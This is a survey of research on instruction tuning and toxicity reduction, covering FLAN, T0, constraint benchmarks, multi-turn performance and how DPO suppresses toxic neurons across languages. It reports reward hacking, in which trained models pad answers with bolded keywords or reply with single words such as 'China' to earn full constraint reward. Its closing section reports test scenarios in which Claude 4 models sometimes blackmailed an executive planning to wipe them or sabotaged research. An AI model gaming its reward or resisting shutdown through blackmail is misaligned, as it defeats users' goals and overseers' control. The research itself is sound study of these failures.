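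Reducing toxicity seems to require a smaller change to a model than improving its mathematics. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter base model received only the part of alignment that a change to its output layer can capture. Its toxicity score on ToxiGen fell from 0.77 to zero, while its accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 3.7% to 14.0%, still below that of the fully tuned model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that changing only this layer is an inefficient way to bring out mathematical ability, so the low GSM8K score doesn't show that the ability was missing, but this objection doesn't affect the toxicity result.

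### When more data still helps

Zhou and colleagues found no benefit from up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, but they judged this by ChatGPT's ratings of helpfulness. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) tested small datasets on constraints as well and got a different result.

They selected a tenth of the examples from each of two large datasets. To score a candidate, they found five varied and difficult prompts on related subjects, placed the candidate before each one as a worked example, and measured how much this helped the model predict the right response. They added the candidates that helped most to the training set, leaving out any that were too similar to ones already chosen.

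The table compares models trained on the selected tenth with models trained on everything. The preference column shows how far the selected data's wins exceeded its losses, as a percentage of prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

| Model and dataset | Preference lead of selected data | IFEval, selected data | IFEval, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPT4-Alpaca | 21.5 | 42.4 | 48.8 |
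| Llama-3.1-8B, WizardLM | 16.9 | 51.2 | about 53 |
| Mistral-7B, GPT4-Alpaca | 26.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 |
| Mistral-7B, WizardLM | 30.8 | 48.4 | 50.9 |

In all four cases, the judge preferred the models trained on less data, but those models were worse at following verifiable constraints. Training on subsets chosen by four other methods also gave lower IFEval scores than training on the full data. Han and Huang conclude that following instructions depends more on the amount of training data, while general answer quality depends more on which examples are used.

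This fits the earlier experiments fairly well. A model can learn to give a helpful-looking answer from very few examples, or even from responses alone, but a small dataset covers fewer of the many possible combinations of exact requirements. The models trained on responses alone had the same weakness on InFoBench.

The amount of training could also have caused the gap. Every model went through its data three times, so those trained on the full datasets received about ten times as many parameter updates. Han and Huang didn't test whether training longer on the selected examples would close the gap.

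## Do the gains hold on unfamiliar tasks, constraints and conversations?

Tuned models usually beat their base models on kinds of tasks that weren't in their training data, although part of the early gains came from learning what form an answer should take. They are less dependable with unfamiliar constraints, and training them to follow constraints can make their answers worse. They also do much worse when a user explains a request bit by bit over several messages.

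### Leaving whole groups of tasks out of training

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 academic datasets into 12 groups, such as translation, sentiment and textual entailment. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset and used them to tune LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter base model from Google, into a model called FLAN.

To test FLAN on entailment, the researchers tuned a copy on data with no entailment datasets. They also left out the paraphrase datasets, because recognising a paraphrase is a similar skill. Every group they tested needed its own copy of the model. The table compares FLAN with its base model on four held-out tasks:

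| Held-out task | Base model, no examples | Base model, 5 or 10 examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1, textual entailment (accuracy, %) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| StoryCloze, choosing a story's ending (accuracy, %) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| SST-2, sentiment (accuracy, %) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |

For translation and sentiment, a few worked examples helped the base model about as much as tuning did. Tuning probably just clarified what the model was supposed to do there. On the other two tasks, FLAN did better than even the base model with examples, so tuning on different tasks had added something that the examples didn't.

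FLAN gained little on tasks that already amount to continuing a text, because an instruction adds nothing when the base model would do the task correctly without one. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a plausible next event, FLAN scored 56.4% and the base model 57.0%. FLAN beat the base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks of this kind.

Wei and colleagues added groups of training tasks one at a time, and average performance on the held-out groups rose with nearly every addition and was still rising at the seventh and last. Including instructions in the training also helped. A version trained only on inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs" followed by its French translation, averaged 37.3 on four held-out groups, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. A version trained with only the dataset's name before each input averaged 46.6.

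Tuning helped the two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse at held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks used up the small models' capacity. But tuning can't always harm models this small, because a similar project published a month later got good results with a 3-billion-parameter model.

### T0 and the wording of prompts

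The later project, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021), also used 62 datasets but trained one main model, the 11-billion-parameter T0. It kept four kinds of task out of training entirely: entailment, working out what a pronoun refers to, completing sentences, and deciding which sense of a word is meant. T0 beat its base model on every held-out dataset and matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times as large, on 9 of 11.

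The researchers encouraged the 36 volunteers who wrote T0's prompts to be creative. In one prompt for spotting duplicate questions, the user poses as a Quora administrator deciding whether to merge two posts. Training on more prompts per dataset generally raised T0's scores on held-out tasks and made them depend less on the wording. Wei and colleagues, however, found almost no benefit from extra templates. Webson and colleagues think their prompts were more varied, which could explain both the different results and why their smaller models improved.

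Sensitivity to wording is a practical problem because users can't try several versions of every request. Webson and colleagues tested GPT-3 on one entailment dataset using ten differently worded prompts. It scored 58.8% with the wording its developers had published, but its median with the other nine was 53%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

T0 had the opposite problem on HellaSwag. Its median accuracy was 33.7% with an instruction and 57.9% without one, so an instruction can make even a tuned model worse at a task.

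These results are good evidence that the gains generalise across academic tasks. They are weaker evidence about ordinary requests, where Ouyang and colleagues found the FLAN and T0 data less useful than their own. Held-out academic tasks are still a lot like the training tasks, since many of them require a short answer from a fixed list.

### How much can a model gain by learning the format?

When a task has a short, fixed list of answers, a model can get some right by guessing. If reviews must be labelled "positive" or "negative", a model that picks a label at random is right half the time, but one that replies "I enjoyed it too" is always marked wrong. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tested how much of the benefit of instruction tuning could come from learning to guess among the allowed answers.

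They used the English part of Super-NaturalInstructions, with 756 tasks for training and 119 others for testing, and a T5 model with 770 million parameters. Each prompt normally contained a definition of the task and one or two worked examples. The researchers damaged these in two ways:

- They stripped the definitions. For classification tasks, only the list of allowed labels remained. For tasks with free-form answers, nothing did.
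- They replaced the worked examples in the training prompts with misleading ones, which had the right format but wrong answers.

Models trained on stripped definitions did almost as well on new tasks as models trained on the originals. So did models trained on misleading examples when each task had at most 50 training items. With 200 items per task, correct examples gave slightly better results.

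Kung and Peng then compared tuned models with random guessing on the classification tasks:

| Model | Answers that are an allowed label | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| T5, untuned | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5, tuned on one item per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random guess among the labels | 100% | 42.6% |
| T0 | 64.6% | 34.0% |
| T0, forced to choose an allowed label | 100% | 51.3% |

Tuning on one item per task more than tripled the score, but a program that ignored the question would have done as well. Evaluators should report such a baseline. The same table also has evidence of ability beyond producing the right format. T0 beat random guessing by almost nine points when it had to choose an allowed label, and T5 reached 52% with 200 training items per task.

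The experiment also shows less about instructions than it seems to, because the models always had another clue to the task. The models with stripped definitions still had two worked examples in each prompt, and the models with misleading examples had the definition. When Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from training prompts that had no examples, performance on new tasks fell by about a third.

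Models tuned on more varied instructions seem to rely more on the instructions they are given. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, which its developers tuned on 52,000 different instructions. On tasks with free-form answers, removing the task definition lowered its score from 44.4 to 34.8 on a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. On classification tasks, its score fell by only about three points, probably because a list of labels often reveals the task.

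Models trained with one fixed instruction are at the other extreme. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. One of them, LLaGA, was right 84% of the time. When the researchers told it to name the least likely category instead, it repeated its original answer for about 97% of the items it had classified correctly. It usually kept classifying even when they replaced the instruction with a sentence about ducks planning a concert. Some of the other models were less rigid, but LLaGA had clearly learned its task from the training prompts without learning to follow the instruction in them.

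Kung and Peng acknowledge that the base model may already understand instructions to some extent, which would fit the finding that models can learn to answer requests by training on responses alone. If so, learning the format still matters to users, because it may let them use an ability the model already had. But a higher score on held-out tasks then doesn't prove that the training taught the model to understand instructions.

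### New labellers, new languages and code

A model trained on human preferences might fit only the people who supplied them. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four, and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of labellers they hadn't been trained on 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those they had.

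Random guessing would be right half the time, so the reward models kept nearly 90% of their advantage over chance. But all five groups had passed the same hiring test, which favoured people who agreed with the researchers. The result therefore shows that the reward models could predict the preferences of similar people, but it is weak evidence about users with different tastes or from other countries.

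InstructGPT also followed some instructions of kinds that were very rare in its training data. It wrote the French story about a time-travelling frog that GPT-3 had failed to write, and its answer to the question about computer code was mostly right.

The researchers consider this promising because nobody can write training examples for every task. But they didn't count how often it worked, so the examples show that the training can carry over to other kinds of prompts, but not how reliably. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

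### Exact constraints

Many developers test instruction following with constraints that a short program can check, because success is hard to score when instructions are vague. The best-known test, IFEval (2023), has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints, such as a maximum number of sentences or a required word. The constraints all come from just 25 templates. By mid-2025, many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters.

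Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models too closely on those 25 templates. They wrote 58 new ones and combined them with unpublished user requests to make the 300 prompts of IFBench. One constraint requires a response to have two statements for every question. Another requires every nth word to be in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models when IFBench came out, scored below 50%. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

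The researchers deliberately made the new constraints difficult, so that gap doesn't directly measure overfitting. A better test changes only the numbers. For example, Pyatkin and colleagues trained one model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently did worse than models trained on the same range as the test, so they had partly learned particular numbers. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

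Some kinds of constraint also transferred better than others. Leaving capitalisation or formatting constraints out of the training data barely changed the IFEval score, but leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered it more.

### Training on constraints

A program that can check a constraint can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. For this purpose, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFTrain, a set of 29 more constraint templates that do not appear in IFBench. They combined these with the IFEval templates, attached one or several constraints to each request, and rewarded the model for every constraint it met.

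They started with an earlier version of Tülu 3 8B that had been through instruction tuning and DPO. The last column of the table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model rates answers to general requests:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B as released | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| After training on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
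| After training with an added reward for quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

(The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for the IFBench score after training, but its tables give 44.6.)

The training improved how well the model followed new constraints, raising its score on IFBench's constraints about words from 7.0% to 48.1%. But general answers got worse, and a judge given the IFBench requests without their constraints preferred the answers from before the training.

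In one published example, the prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices, and required at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model wrote the keywords in bold over and over, which met constraints but didn't answer the question.

This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing the task it was meant to measure. The program that calculated the reward could count words and find keywords, but it could not check whether the answer was about flowers. Repeating keywords is easier than writing a good answer that meets several awkward constraints, and if the model happens to repeat them, reinforcement learning makes it do so more often.

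To discourage this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model that scores the quality of the response. If $V$ is the reward for the constraints and $S$ is the quality score, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

If a prompt has one constraint worth one point, a good answer that meets it earns 2, a bad answer that meets it earns 0.5, and any answer that misses it earns 0. The scoring now rewards good writing, but a page of keywords that meets its constraint still earns more than an excellent answer that is one word over its limit.

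Training with the combined reward restored most of the quality that the model had lost on general requests, but it also removed most of the gain on IFBench, where the score dropped from 44.6 to 30. The researchers describe the combined reward as a good balance, but 30 is only 4.5 points above the model's score of 25.5 before training. This run lasted 1,100 steps, while typical runs took about 2,000, so longer training might have helped.

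### Current models on harder documents

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that scores models on both constraints and content. In most of its 784 tasks, a model drafts a document from an outline, and each constraint applies to a single section. A section might have to be in German, explain how a tournament began, and use a certain word three times. A program checks the requirements it can, and a judge model decides whether the text has the required content. The remaining tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole text.

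The researchers tested 17 models, most of them from 2026. These are the average scores for six of them:

| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

A score is roughly the share of constraints a model met, so a model that scores 0.96 could still often miss at least one constraint in a long document. If a model had a 0.96 probability of meeting each of 20 constraints, independently, it would meet all of them only 44% of the time.

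The best models' scores fell only slightly as the number of constraints per section increased. On short documents, GPT-5.5 fell from 0.97 with the fewest constraints to 0.93 with the most, while GPT-5 nano fell from 0.71 to 0.47. Constraints in one section also made small models more likely to make mistakes in other sections.

No model scored above 0.85 on either set of whole-text tasks, even though these tasks have far fewer constraints. One likely reason is that a model has more chances to break a rule that applies to the whole text. If it has a 1% chance of breaking a rule in each sentence, it will follow the rule through 10 sentences about 90% of the time, but through 100 sentences only about 37% of the time. The constraints may also be easier to miss in whole-text tasks, which state them in ordinary prose, whereas tasks with an outline list them as bullet points under each section. Testing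 the same whole-text constraints as a list would help show whether the format matters.

People checked 305 of the judge model's decisions and found that it had accepted 45 of the 78 responses they considered failures, so the true scores for content are probably lower. This leniency is unlikely to explain the poor whole-text results, because in a separate comparison the judge was even more lenient when it read the entire document.

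### When a one-word reply earns full marks

Goldstein and colleagues also tested how well training on constraints generalises. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on either IFTrain or LIFT-Train, a training set made in the same way as their own benchmark. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are outside tests in which judges assess a wider range of requirements:

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
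|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

Each kind of training mostly improved scores on tests that resemble it. IFTrain's constraints are different from IFBench's, so in one sense the rise from 0.270 to 0.430 is real generalisation. But neither IFBench nor the training reward measures whether the response does what the user asked. LIFT-Train nearly doubled the score on its own benchmark and raised no other benchmark score by more than 0.011. The changes on the two outside tests are so small that they could be due to chance.

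Response lengths are more revealing. During training on IFTrain, the median reply to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps, and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of replies had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8 out of 1. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the 1911 Chinese revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model replied only "China" and earned the full reward.

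With that prompt, answering with a single word is a tempting trick because it can't break the rule. A real chapter would be very hard to write without using "the" more than four times, so an honest attempt would probably score close to zero.

LIFT-Train lowers the reward for replies with no content by including content in the score. If a whole-text task has two constraints that a program can check and two about content, such a reply can get at most half the reward. Goldstein and colleagues write that these replies score close to zero, which seems too strong given their formula. Replies stayed between 389 and 534 words throughout training, and none with fewer than 30 words scored highly.

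The content reward is a plausible reason for the difference, but the prompts differed too. The LIFT-Train prompts are requests for documents on Wikipedia subjects, so they need long answers, while the IFTrain prompts came from real chatbot conversations. The researchers partly controlled for this by training on whole-text tasks alone, which look more like IFTrain's, and again the replies didn't collapse. A cleaner test would add a content reward when training on the IFTrain prompts.

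Training on one type of task improved performance on the other. With the larger Qwen3-32B, training only on section constraints raised the whole-text score from 0.604 to 0.805, and training only on whole-text constraints raised the section score from 0.691 to 0.798. Training on both raised the whole-text and section scores the most, to 0.896 and 0.919 respectively. Models can evidently apply what they learn from one type of constraint to another, at least when the documents and the judge stay the same.

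### When users explain themselves gradually

In all of these tests, the user states the whole request at once, but people often don't. They may ask for something vague, look at the answer, and then add what they forgot.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested an easy kind of conversation, in which the user makes a request and, after the model responds, asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7% on IFBench constraints in this setting when they trained it only on single messages, and 68.6% when they trained it on conversations. For this model, constraint training on single messages carried over well to a second request that stated what to change.

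Combining details from several messages into one answer is harder. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. They split complete instructions into pieces, the first of which gave the general aim. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

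One of the original problems is about a boy called Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and asks how long he needs to get 60. Split up, it might go like this:

| Message | What the user reveals | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jay wants to know when he'll be ready for a snowball fight | Unknown |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | Unknown |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | Unknown |
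| 4 | He needs 60 | 3 hours, if none melt |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

After the fourth message, "3 hours" looks like a complete answer. The last message means Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so the model has to discard its earlier answer and recalculate.

The models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the average drop at 35% or 39%, without the same starting figures.) Every model did worse, from the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time. Performance dropped even when the user sent only two messages.

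The scoring rules favoured the models in these conversations. The program checked each answer and ended the conversation as soon as one was correct, so a model could make several attempts. The simulated user also always supplied everything the model needed, which real users may not do, but it may phrase things in ways that real people wouldn't. The researchers checked several hundred conversations by hand and found errors that hurt the model in fewer than 2% of them.

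To see what had gone wrong, Laban and colleagues ran the same conversations repeatedly and measured each model's best runs and the gap between its best and worst runs. The best runs were only slightly worse than with complete instructions, but the gap was much larger. This suggests that the models could still do most of the tasks but had become unreliable.

The researchers attribute this to a few behaviors. The models wrote long replies and offered full solutions too early, guessing at missing details where a person would probably ask a question first. They then relied too much on those first attempts after the user had corrected the details.

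Instruction tuning could have encouraged these habits, since many of its datasets pair a complete request with a complete answer and so give a model little practice at asking for details. But the study tested 15 tuned models and no base models, so it can't show whether tuning made models more or less reliable. More training on conversations might help, as it did for LIMA, although Zhou and colleagues didn't deliberately hold back parts of the request when they tested that model.

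## Does lower toxicity carry over to other prompts, languages and situations?

Training a model on English examples of toxic and harmless text also makes it less toxic in other languages, though the effect is weaker in languages the model handles less well. This is probably because the model uses many of the same internal mechanisms for toxic text in every language, and the training suppresses those mechanisms without removing them. Whether broader good behaviour, such as not blackmailing people, carries over to new situations depends heavily on the training data.

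### English training, 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train six base models on English text only. The training set had 24,576 pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence, and the training taught the models to prefer the harmless one.

The test prompts came from RTP-LX, a multilingual set of about 1,000 toxic prompts. Professionals had translated some of them from RealToxicityPrompts and written others to suit a particular culture. The researchers sampled and scored 25 continuations per prompt, as in the original test. The table gives averages over 17 languages, including the perplexity of the continuations according to a separate model:

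| Model | Toxicity probability before | Toxicity probability after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

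These are large reductions, and unlike InstructGPT's, they didn't depend on a request for respectful language. Assuming all prompts were equally risky, the share of toxic continuations fell from about 2.5% to 0.16% for mGPT and from about 4% to 0.9% for Llama-3.

The four larger models improved less, but this may be mostly because of how they were trained rather than their size. To save computation, the researchers trained only small added layers in these models, with less than 2% as many parameters as the full model, while they trained every parameter of the two smaller ones.

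The training made the text 13% to 37% worse, as measured by perplexity. It did little damage to knowledge and reasoning in the larger BLOOM, the only model the researchers checked for this. Its scores on three tests changed by less than a point in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese.

The published examples suggest that part of the improvement is a change of style. Before the training, when prompted with a death threat against gay people, mGPT added more threats or insults in English, Chinese and Spanish. Afterwards, it continued the English prompt as if the threat were a quotation from a press release, and the Spanish one as a news report. The harmless continuations in the training data all followed sentences from Wikipedia, so the model may have learned to write more like an encyclopaedia or a newspaper, which would lower toxicity in any language.

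### Where the transfer was weakest

mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Of the 17 languages, these four had the least text in its pre-training data. It improved most in languages related to English, such as Spanish, Dutch and Swedish.

Li and colleagues suspected that the transfer depends on how similarly a model represents English and the other language. To measure this similarity, they took 200 toxic prompts available in every language. For each foreign version, they found the English prompt with the most similar internal representation and counted how often it was the correct translation. Toxicity fell more in languages where the match was correct more often (a correlation of 0.73, which accounts for about half of the variation between languages). This fits their explanation, but these languages also tend to share English's alphabet and word order and to have more training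 text, so it is hard to tell which of these factors matters most.

The 17 languages are the ones Perspective supports, and all of them have a fair amount of text online. The transfer could be much worse in languages with less text. Perspective can also miss abuse outside English. The researchers didn't check whether the training reduced insults specific to one culture, which English examples are unlikely to cover.

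The result also doesn't extend to refusals. Earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite found that training models to refuse harmful instructions transferred poorly to other languages, including Chinese. Continuing a hateful sentence politely seems to be a different skill from recognising a dangerous request.

### Tuned models on multilingual web text

Few developers train only on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested 62 models, many of them tuned for general use. They made 425,000 prompts in the same 17 languages by cutting web documents in half. Toxic text was scarce in nine of the languages, so about a sixth of the prompts came from machine-translated text. Each model wrote ten continuations for each of 5,000 prompts per language.

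Base models had an average Perspective score of 0.281. Tuned models scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower, a modest difference. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random score from a base model would be higher than one from a tuned model only about 61% of the time. Instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models were almost equally toxic, and among models trained on the same preference data, the choice of algorithm made little difference. The comparison between base and tuned models is less controlled than Li and colleagues' because it averages over different model families.

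The next table groups languages by how much text and other data exist for them. Each cell gives the average toxicity score and then the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of ten:

| Tuned model | Most data | Medium | Least data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 / 26.4% | 0.207 / 28.7% | 0.216 / 27.1% |
| Aya-101 | 0.179 / 34.0% | 0.203 / 35.0% | 0.212 / 39.4% |
| BLOOMZ (7.1B) | 0.182 / 34.2% | 0.169 / 28.9% | 0.222 / 41.6% |

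All three models had their highest average toxicity score in the languages with the least data. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the differences were small, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation didn't rise steadily as the amount of data fell. The multilingual models were especially toxic in Hindi and Czech, which in the other study were also among the languages where DPO training in English reduced mGPT's toxicity least.

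A model that is less toxic than another in English isn't necessarily less toxic in other languages. Jain and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma 7B, both tuned on English-only preference data. The version trained on AI judgments was less toxic in English, and the version trained on human judgments was less toxic in other languages. The two also differed in other parts of their training, so the source of the judgments may not explain the difference.

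Multilingual models also scored higher for toxicity on these web documents, which average about 400 tokens, than on RTP-LX or real messages from chatbot users. Jain and colleagues think prompt length partly explains the difference, and suspect that preference training protects models better against the kind of messages users type than against toxic web text. If so, tests with short prompts may understate how toxic tuned models are on long documents.

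### How DPO suppresses toxic words

DPO compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ with a harmless continuation $y_+$ and a toxic one $y_-$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training makes the harmless continuation twice as likely and the toxic one a hundred times less likely. The bracket is then ln(200), or about 5.3, and the loss is 0.46. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so it can fall while the model keeps whatever it uses to produce toxic text.

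In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that this happened in GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. They also built the English pairs that Li and colleagues later used.

As GPT-2 processes a token, it keeps a running list of 1,024 numbers, the vector $x$, which each layer updates. Part of every layer is a block of 4,096 neurons. Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it becomes active, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to $x$ in proportion to its activation $m_i$:

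$$\text{update}=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=g(x\cdot k_i)$$

The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into something close to zero.

A value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. If $e_w$ is the vector for token $w$ and $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, adding $m_i v_i$ multiplies that token's weight in the final probabilities by $\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i)$, ignoring the effect of later layers. For example, if $e_w\cdot v_i$ is 2 for a swear word and 0 for every other token, an activation of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the swear word by about 20, while an activation of 0.1 multiplies them by only about 1.2.

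To find neurons like this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to use GPT-2's internal state to recognise toxic comments. The classifier amounts to a direction in the space of possible states, and they picked the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. Some of these promote swear words, and others promote insults such as "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting one of the vectors from the model's state in the last layer lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 on a set of 1,199 particularly provocative prompts.

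DPO lowered it to 0.208. The model's weights barely changed, and the toxic value vectors were practically the same as before, but their neurons responded less strongly. In the example above, DPO would leave the 2 unchanged and lower the activation from 1.5 towards 0.1.

It does this through tiny changes in many neurons in earlier layers, which together shift $x$ slightly so that it no longer matches the keys of the toxic neurons. Most of the earlier value vectors moved in the opposite direction to this shift, but they still contribute to it because neurons at rest usually have small negative activations, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the direction.

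The toxic vectors are still there, and Lee and colleagues reactivated them by multiplying the keys of only seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, with no loss of fluency. They suspect that preference training changes the model so little because it penalises moving far from the original. This may also partly explain why later tuning can bring toxicity back.

### The same neurons in many languages

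Li and colleagues looked for toxic neurons in mGPT in much the same way, using English comments and prompts. They identified 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic text and were active when the model continued toxic prompts. The value vectors of some of these neurons promote words for the same idea in several languages. One promotes sexual terms in languages including English, Spanish, French and Russian.

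Turning down all 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning up four of them made the model complete "I want to" obscenely in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. After DPO on English text, the average activation of the 36 neurons was lower in every language. The training didn't need examples in Korean or Arabic because it acted on neurons that respond to toxic prompts in those languages too.

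### How much the toxic neurons explain

These experiments show that a few neurons can have a strong effect on toxicity, but researchers chose how hard to push them. DPO may change the same neurons much less. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this by taking four untuned models and setting the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. All the other neurons stayed as they were. If these neurons explained DPO's effect, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did with DPO:

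| Model | Untuned | 256 toxic neurons changed | DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The toxic neurons account for about a quarter of the effect in the model that Lee and colleagues studied and almost none of it in two of the others. The rest comes from small shifts in activation across the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the model's state away from the toxic direction and the others moved it closer, so the improvement is the net result of many opposing shifts.

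Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations are normally positive or negative. Activations generally fell in neurons whose vectors point towards toxicity and rose in those whose vectors point away. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO activations lowered toxicity by more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and by nearly as much in the other two models. This result is less impressive given that the four groups include every neuron whose activation shifted in the direction that reduces toxicity, which is more than half of all neurons.

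A better test of the explanation is to use it to reduce toxicity without DPO. In each untuned model, the researchers raised or lowered the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, depending on the direction of each neuron's vector. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though they became somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences.

These studies all looked at MLP neurons, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, reduced toxicity by adjusting selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Toxicity therefore seems unlikely to be confined to one small, removable part of a model.

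Yang and colleagues' account is still compatible with the transfer between languages, because small shifts away from a toxic direction should reduce toxicity in any language where that direction means roughly the same thing. But nobody has repeated their test in several languages, so it isn't clear how much of mGPT's improvement in a language such as Spanish came from the 36 shared neurons.

### Good behaviour beyond polite language

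In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether training against misbehaviour carries over to new situations. Their tests measure actions such as blackmail and sabotage, not toxic language, so the results are evidence about alignment training in general and can't show whether a model would become less abusive.

In one test, the model works as an email assistant for a fictional company. It learns that an executive plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In two similar tests, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

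Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in tests designed to tempt them. The researchers think the main reason is that nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in these tests the models acted on their own and used tools. Without relevant training, the models may have relied on what they had learned in pre-training about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

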